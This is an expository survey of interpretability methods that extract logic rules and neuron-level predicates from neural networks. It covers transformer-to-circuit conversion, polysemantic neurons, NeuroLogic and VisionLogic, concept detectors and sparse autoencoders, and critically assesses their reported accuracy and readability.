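If a transformer doesn't have natural on/off conditions, one could replace it with a system that does. Li, Fan and colleagues converted two language models into circuits made of true-or-false conditions. They describe this in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, a November 2026 preprint marked as a preliminary version. The models were DistilGPT2 (6 blocks, 82 million parameters) and BERT-base (12 blocks, 109 million parameters), both already trained to sort tweets into four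 emotions.

The circuit gives each token one of a limited number of states instead of a list of real numbers. Queries and keys become short codes, so their product becomes a table with a few hundred entries, which can be written exactly as logic. The circuit replaces softmax with a yes-or-no selection of tokens. In order selection, a head selects every token whose score is close to the highest. In rule selection, a learned rule determines which tokens the head selects. The circuit then uses predicates such as "head 0 selects at least two tokens in state s", which work for inputs of any length. Rules compute each token's next state from these predicates, and after the last block a vote over the predicates determines the emotion.

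Li and colleagues convert the last block first and work backwards. After each step, they retrain the remaining blocks to work with the new circuit. They use only the training tweets that the original model classified correctly. The table shows averages over three runs on 1,421 test tweets.

| | DistilGPT2: accuracy | Agreement with the model | BERT: accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
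| Original model | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Word counts only | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The last row is a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word fragment and ignores their order. The order-selection circuit for DistilGPT2 is only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than this classifier, a difference of about 36 tweets. With rule selection, the BERT circuit is about as accurate as the classifier, and the DistilGPT2 circuit is 6.6 points less accurate. The circuits do better against it on 2,000 tweets from other tasks, where the order-selection versions agree with their models on 62% and 59% of tweets, compared with 43% and 46% for the classifier.

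A circuit that disagrees with the original model on about 30% of tweets is too inaccurate to serve as its specification, and a proof about the circuit wouldn't carry over to the model. Replacing only the last one to three blocks keeps agreement between 82% and 93%, but the earlier blocks have been retrained by then, so this hybrid doesn't describe the original network either. The circuit is more promising as a replacement for the model. It consists entirely of finite logic, so someone who runs it instead of the model could try to prove properties of it with standard tools for digital circuits, although Li and colleagues don't attempt this.

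"Learning Formal Specifications of Neural Networks from the States of Their Neurons" includes a theorem that limits how errors build up across blocks. Each block has a contract that specifies which states it should produce from the states it is meant to receive. The share of inputs on which the whole circuit is wrong is at most the sum of the shares on which the individual contracts fail. If six blocks and the final vote each failed on 5% of tweets, the circuit would be wrong on at most 35%. The theorem lets researchers check a deep network one block at a time, but the guarantee weakens with depth. In a network with a hundred blocks, a failure rate of 1% per block would raise the limit to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

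## Why the rules are hard to read, and attempts to give them meaning

A solver can prove a rule that nobody understands. One rule that Gopinath and colleagues learned for CLIP predicts a mistake if neuron 139445 is at most −1.788 and two other neurons exceed certain thresholds. This rule did no better than chance on new images, but a person would learn very little even from a correct rule of this form.

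If the numbering runs position by position, neuron 139445 is value 181 of the 1,024 for an image patch just below and to the left of the center. The other two conditions concern value 380 at a patch near the left edge and value 223 at a patch in the upper half. This gives each neuron's location but not its meaning. By the 18th layer, attention has mixed information from other patches into every position, so value 181 may depend on something elsewhere in the image.

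### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. As a result, we often can't interpret a neuron by looking at images that activate it and naming what they have in common.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied four networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They found a neuron in one of the networks, ResNet-50, that responds to both fox ears and church tops, and they suggest that the triangular shape may explain this. A second neuron also responds to fox ears, so neurons and features do not correspond one to one.

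They also counted how many classes use each neuron. For each image, they ranked the neurons in the last layer before the output by how much each added to the score of the predicted class. They then kept only as many of the top neurons as were needed to give the same prediction. In a network called ConvNeXt, one neuron was kept for at least 1% of the images in 534 of the 1,000 classes. In another, Swin, the most widely used neuron reached that level in 327 classes.

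A neuron that is used for many classes doesn't necessarily have several meanings. One ResNet neuron responds to the beaks of jays, vultures and kites, which all fit the single meaning "beak". But it is hard to think of one visible feature that would help identify half of all ImageNet classes. There is more direct evidence that the fox and church neuron has several meanings, although it depends on people judging what highlighted image regions show.

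### Why an exact rule may have no short description

Suppose a network measures three features of an image: fox ears (f), church tops (c) and truck tires (t). Each is 0 if the feature is absent and positive if it is present. The network has only two neurons for them:

- N₁ = f + c
- N₂ = f + t

The pattern "N₁ on, N₂ on" is precise, and a computer can check it immediately. Its full description is "fox ears, or a church top together with truck tires", so a photograph of a garbage truck outside a church satisfies it without containing a fox. In a dataset where every photograph shows a single subject, only photographs of foxes satisfy the pattern, so a researcher might describe it as just "fox ears".

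The short description fits the data, but a contract covers every input, so a solver would still have to check the truck and the church. If the postcondition were "the predicted class is fox", that photograph could be a counterexample.

Longer patterns make this worse. If a pattern has 15 conditions and each neuron can be on for either of two reasons, the full description has up to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of reasons. Many of them may be impossible, but someone has to show that before leaving them out. An "off" condition requires every feature that would activate the neuron to be absent or outweighed by something else. For a neuron that helps identify hundreds of classes, the list of these features could be long.

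Shortening a pattern doesn't necessarily make it readable, because a single condition on a neuron that responds to many things can be harder to explain than ten conditions on neurons that each respond to one thing.

### Translating patterns into inputs

One way to avoid naming neurons is to describe a pattern in terms of the network's inputs. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues did this with boxes and with minimal assignments.

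A box gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and every point within these limits satisfies the pattern. A closed pattern is a set of linear inequalities, as explained in the first section. A whole box satisfies an inequality if its worst corner does, and that corner takes the upper limit for some inputs and the lower limit for others. A linear program can then search for the box whose side lengths have the largest sum.

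Maximising total width can produce a box that covers almost nothing. For the small network's pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", suppose x₂ must be at least −2. The region is then a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The rectangle with the largest area has x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and −1, so its total width is 2 + 1 = 3. The triangle's bottom edge has a total width of 4 + 0 = 4, so the linear program returns that edge instead, although it has no area.

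Gopinath and colleagues also required each box to include as many recorded inputs as possible, which should help. Even so, the boxes they published for ACAS Xu allow only a single value for some inputs. The "clear of conflict" box fixes the intruder's speed at 300 and its heading at −2.83 radians. The "strong left" box fixes the distance at 499, and the paper gives its lower limit for the intruder's angle as −0.314, which is greater than the upper limit of −3.14. Specialists could read and confirm these properties, but a real encounter would almost never match the fixed values exactly.

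A minimal assignment keeps only the input values needed to guarantee the pattern. One example is the ACAS Xu property in which the speeds of both aircraft don't matter. It is easy to understand, but it again fixes the distance and two angles at exact values. The method also tries removing values one at a time, so trying them in a different order could give a different explanation.

Both methods worked on ACAS Xu because it has few inputs and they have names. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box has 784 ranges, and "pixel 312 is between 0.1 and 0.4" is no easier to interpret than a condition on a neuron. Gopinath and colleagues therefore displayed each box as pictures, with every pixel at its minimum, maximum or average value, or at a random value within its range. For layer properties, they drew boxes around five images that satisfied the same pattern. The pictures show one digit in several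 handwriting styles, which suggests that the pattern captures more than one image. But a viewer still has to guess what the pictures have in common, and the researchers didn't test whether people guess correctly.

### Human-named features in the postcondition

In 2023, Gopinath and colleagues introduced feature-guided analysis, in which Prophecy learns rules whose conclusion is a feature people can name, instead of a predicted class. For example, a rule might be that if certain neurons are above certain thresholds, the image shows a runway with skid marks.

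This gives the whole pattern a name without explaining any of its neurons. An engineer can use such a rule to search for images with a feature, or to relate the network to a requirement that mentions skid marks. However, people first have to label the feature in many images. A solver can't prove the rule, because it has no formal definition of which images show skid marks. The name's reliability therefore has to be judged from test results, and the runway rules had an average test precision of only about 77%.

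A reliable rule of this kind also wouldn't show that the network uses the feature. A layer can contain information about skid marks that has no effect on the output. To connect the feature to the network's behavior, a researcher needs a second rule that links the pattern to an output, and must check how often the pattern and the feature occur together.

### NeuroLogic

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, try to translate the individual conditions. Their method, NeuroLogic, has three steps.

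1. For each class, find neurons whose values separate that class from the others, and give each neuron a threshold. The conditions "this neuron is at or above its threshold" are the predicates.
2. Record which combinations of predicates occur for inputs of the class, join the combinations by "or", and use a decision tree to shorten the result.
3. Describe each predicate in terms of the input, which the researchers call *grounding*.

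The first step scores a threshold t by its purity,

purity(t) = share of the class at or above t + share of the other inputs below t.

A perfect threshold scores 2. One that every input reaches scores 1, because it includes the whole class but excludes nothing else.

In the five-input example from the section on decision trees, N₁₁ is at least 1 for all three inputs in class 1 and below 1 for one of the other two, so its purity is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. N₁₂ can't score above 1 for class 1, because its values are low for that class and the method tests for high ones. But the correct rule was "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", so NeuroLogic gives its lowest score to a neuron that the rule uses. N₁₂ can still be a predicate for the other class, where it scores 1.67.

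The method selects neurons that are high for the class, so it would tend to produce rules without "not". Geng and colleagues note that their final rules rarely contain "not" and conclude that neurons act as filters that each respond to specific input patterns, but the selection method could also explain this result.

#### Four small benchmarks

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with three other methods on small networks. The most recent of the three, CGXPlain, extracts rules layer by layer. XOR is an artificial task, MB-ER and MB-HIST use data from breast cancer patients, and MAGIC uses simulated telescope signals. Each cell gives NeuroLogic's result first and CGXPlain's second.

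| | XOR | MB-ER | MB-HIST | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.6% / 96.7% | 92.8% / 92.4% | 90.7% / 89.4% | 84.6% / 84.4% |
| Agreement with the network | 90.3% / 92.4% | 92.7% / 94.7% | 92.0% / 89.1% | 90.8% / 91.5% |
| Seconds | 1.2 / 9.1 | 6.0 / 463 | 2.3 / 285 | 17 / 45 |
| Combinations joined by "or" | 10.8 / 3.6 | 5.8 / 5.9 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 6.0 / 7.4 |
| Conditions in total (estimated) | 73 / 10 | 21 / 22 | 10 / 28 | 22 / 12 |

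NeuroLogic is clearly faster, but the claim that its rules are consistently the shortest doesn't hold. The last row of the table is an estimate because the published figures for rule length seem to mix two measures. The paper lists an average of 1,513 conditions per combination for one rival on MAGIC. That dataset has only ten input features, which need at most 20 conditions, an upper and a lower limit for each, so the figure must be the total for all 392 combinations. NeuroLogic's figures can't be totals, because that would mean less than one condition per combination. If CGXPlain's figures are also totals, NeuroLogic's rules are shorter than CGXPlain's on MB-HIST, about equal on MB-ER and longer on XOR and MAGIC.

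XOR is the best test of how readable the rules are, because the correct rule is known. The label is 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs rounds to 1, which takes two combinations of two conditions each. NeuroLogic used about 73 conditions and was still wrong on a tenth of the inputs.

The accuracy on MB-HIST is also less impressive than it looks. Only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type of tumor, so a rule that always predicts the common type would be right 91.3% of the time, more often than any of the four methods.

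#### Larger networks

Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to three larger networks, two of them in an earlier version of the paper.

| Network | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Combinations per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers of 256 | 97.64% | 89.38% | 1,637 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 |
| DistilBERT on tweets, layer 6 | 80.59% | 80.58% | 29 |

On MNIST, the rules have one combination for every 3.7 training images, so they are closer to a catalog than to an explanation. Some individual predicates are easy to interpret because the researchers could display a neuron's 784 pixel weights as a picture. The pictures for two of the digit 1 neurons look like strokes leaning left and right, and those for two of the digit 5 neurons look like the digit's upper and lower halves. When the researchers replaced the predicates with a simple comparison between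 the image and these pictures, accuracy fell to 83.44%. Such pictures exist only for neurons whose inputs are pixels, so they don't help with deeper layers.

The results for DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, look much better. The network sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The rules' accuracy rises with depth, from 39% at the first layer to 81% at the sixth and last, where it matches the network's own. But the rules from the last layer apply only after the network has done nearly all its computation. The circuits that Li and colleagues built for similar models were less accurate, but they replaced the whole network. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the rules and the network make the same mistakes.

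The rules for layer 6 have 114 combinations with about 540 conditions in total. To link the rules to words, Geng and colleagues hid one word at a time and checked whether the active combination became false. They also recorded roughly where the word stood, for example at the end of the tweet or after a verb. For sadness, they examined only the strongest combination at each layer. In the first two layers, it depended mostly on common words such as "the", "i" and "of". Words such as "sad" and "depression" became more frequent in the middle layers, and the words listed for layer 6 are all ones such as "sad", "lost" and "nightmare".

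This is the most readable result so far, but the word list leaves out much of the rule's content. Used to detect sad tweets, the words have an F1 score of 0.499, which corresponds to precision and recall of about 50% each. EmoLex, a dictionary of emotional words, scored 0.297, but it is a weak baseline because it wasn't fitted to these tweets. A classifier that learns a weight for each word from the training tweets, like the one Li and colleagues used, would be a stronger baseline.

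#### When the names mislead

For ResNet-50, Geng and colleagues gave the predicates names and wrote rules such as

nose and ears and legs ⇒ English springer.

The underlying predicates held for all 892 images of English springers that were checked. A similar rule for garbage trucks, with tires, truck body and truck head, covered 779 of 904 images.

The first rule is false if read literally, because nearly every dog has a nose, ears and legs, and ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. If the predicates separate springers from other dogs, they must respond to something more specific than their names suggest. The figure of 892 measures recall, so it doesn't show how many other dogs satisfy the rule.

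The names aren't consistent either. One paragraph describes neuron 1196 as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and nearby buildings, and a later one describes it as responding to the body of the truck. Both may be true of a neuron with several meanings, but a reader who sees only "truck body" in the rule would not know that the neuron also responds to the surroundings.

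### Testing whether a name fits

Earlier, Geng and colleagues drew heat maps for the essential neurons of VGG-19 to show which parts of a photograph the neurons respond to. A bright area over a bird's head suggests that a neuron depends on the head, but doesn't prove it.

*VisionLogic* goes further by changing the image. It uses heat maps only to suggest regions, then blurs a region and recomputes the neuron's value. If the value falls below the threshold, Geng and colleagues accept the region as evidence for what the predicate responds to. If not, they blur a larger area and eventually try another kind of heat map.

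This tests whether a region affects a neuron, but the test has weaknesses. Blurring creates an unusual image, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the neuron may react to the blur itself. The threshold is also the neuron's lowest value among the training images for which it was selected. If the neuron's value for an image is only just above that threshold, a small disturbance anywhere in the image could make the predicate false. The test also identifies only a region, so a person still has to decide whether the relevant feature is the ear, its triangular outline or its color.

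The researchers also tested whether the explanations help people. They recruited 531 participants, of whom 465 passed the screening. The participants saw images with the network's predictions, and most groups also saw some kind of explanation. They then guessed the network's predictions for new images shown without explanations. The table shows the share of correct guesses in the last of three sessions.

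| Task | No explanation | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 70.3% | 91.0% |
| Otter or beaver | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 84.1% | 82.9% |

The husky and wolf task tested whether people could detect a bias in the network, and VisionLogic did significantly better than all the alternatives. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report that VisionLogic did significantly better than two other methods, ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation. For the foxes, which represented cases where the network fails, none of the explanation methods beat no explanation.

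This is better evidence of meaning than a researcher's reading of a few pictures, because wrong explanations should lead to wrong guesses. But the participants judged pictures for pairs of classes. They didn't have to understand a complete pattern or predict what a proved rule would cover.

### Concepts instead of neurons

If single neurons rarely match human ideas, one could write rules about something that does. Logic alone doesn't supply terms that match human ideas. *pix2rule* (2021) describes a network that learns both predicates and rules from images. A logic program using the extracted rules solved 91% of a sample of 64 test examples, but the learned predicates didn't correspond to shape, color or position. On another task, the learned rules were easy to interpret because people had defined the predicates in advance.

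*LogicCBMs* (2025) builds named concepts into the network, so the reader doesn't have to guess names for them afterwards. The network first estimates concepts such as "white body", "flat yellow bill" and "orange legs", then combines them in pairs with logic gates. A final classifier adds up the results with learned weights to recognise, for example, a duck. The rules describe this specially designed network, so they can't serve as a specification of an ordinary, already trained classifier.

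For an existing network, researchers can look for a *direction*, a weighted sum of neurons that increases when a concept is present. In the small network, for example, no single first-layer neuron separates class 1 from the rest, but the weighted sum N₁₁ − 0.4·N₁₂ is positive for exactly the inputs in class 1.

Directions can't always separate features, however. In the example with foxes, churches and trucks, any weighted sum of the two neurons has the form

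a·N₁ + b·N₂ = (a + b)·f + a·c + b·t.

Removing churches requires a to be 0 and removing trucks requires b to be 0, but setting both to 0 also removes foxes. No direction responds only to fox ears, because the network stores three features in two neurons.

A common tool for this situation is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which may be active at once. That restriction can resolve the ambiguity. If an image shows at most one of the three subjects, two active neurons must mean a fox. But the same reasoning would mistake a photograph of a church and a truck for one of a fox.

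A typical autoencoder computes each feature as ReLU(w·h + b), where h is the list of values in the layer and w and b are constants. For any threshold t of at least 0, "this feature is above t" is the same as w·h + b > t, a single linear inequality that fits into a solver query as easily as a condition on a neuron. The rule is exact about the weighted sum, but the feature's name is a person's interpretation, often based on the inputs that activate the feature most. The name may not fit inputs that activate it weakly.

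*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces a language for specifications of vision networks in which the predicates are concepts that people can name. One way to give such predicates a precise meaning is to find a direction for each concept inside the network, which usually requires labelled examples. The paper instead proposes using CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so a concept's direction can be computed from text and nobody has to annotate images with it. The analysis then uses CLIP's representation in place of the vision network's own.

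### The new assumption

A rule about wheels or ears is much easier to discuss with an engineer than one about neuron 139445. The gain depends on the assumption that the concept detector is faithful. Write C for "a person would see ears in this image" and D for "the detector reports ears". A solver can at best prove

D ⇒ P, while the reader understands C ⇒ P.

The second statement follows from the first only if D is true whenever C is. If the detector misses 5% of the images with ears, the proof doesn't cover that 5%. If a rule needs three concepts and each detector misses 5% of the images that satisfy the rule in human terms, up to 15% of those images may fall outside the proof. The network Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise bends in the road had the same problem.

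The opposite error, detecting a feature that is absent, is less serious for the proof but more confusing for the reader. If the detector detects ears on a church tower, the contract still holds for that image, but the explanation is wrong.

Using CLIP as a stand-in also assumes that the vision network represents the concept in a corresponding way. CLIP may recognise metal in an image where the vision network relies on the background, so a statement about CLIP's concepts could be true of CLIP but false of the vision network.

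### The case for keeping neurons

Neuron predicates don't need either assumption. Anyone who runs the network can check whether a neuron's value is above a threshold, without labels or a second model. If a rule fails, its claim about the output is wrong, because the condition doesn't depend on a detector that could be wrong instead.

Specifying which neurons are on or off also reduces the number of states the solver has to guess in a ReLU network, but conditions on directions may not. For example, N₁₁ − 0.4·N₁₂ > 0 describes class 1 more completely than "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", but it doesn't determine whether N₁₂ is on or off. A concept that depends on hundreds of neurons might not determine the state of any of them.

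Many uses of these patterns don't require naming them. A monitor can check a pattern that nobody can interpret, and a pattern can serve as an intermediate step in a proof if people have written the requirements at both ends of the proof. Names matter when someone has to judge whether a rule is desirable, for example whether a network recognises wolves by the animal or by the snow around it.

For that purpose, it seems best to keep the neuron rule as the specification and treat the name as a separate claim. The solver checks that the pattern implies the output. People who haven't seen the pattern label whether new images show the proposed concept, and the researcher reports how often the pattern and the labels agree. If agreement is poor, the researcher has to drop the name, but the proof still holds.
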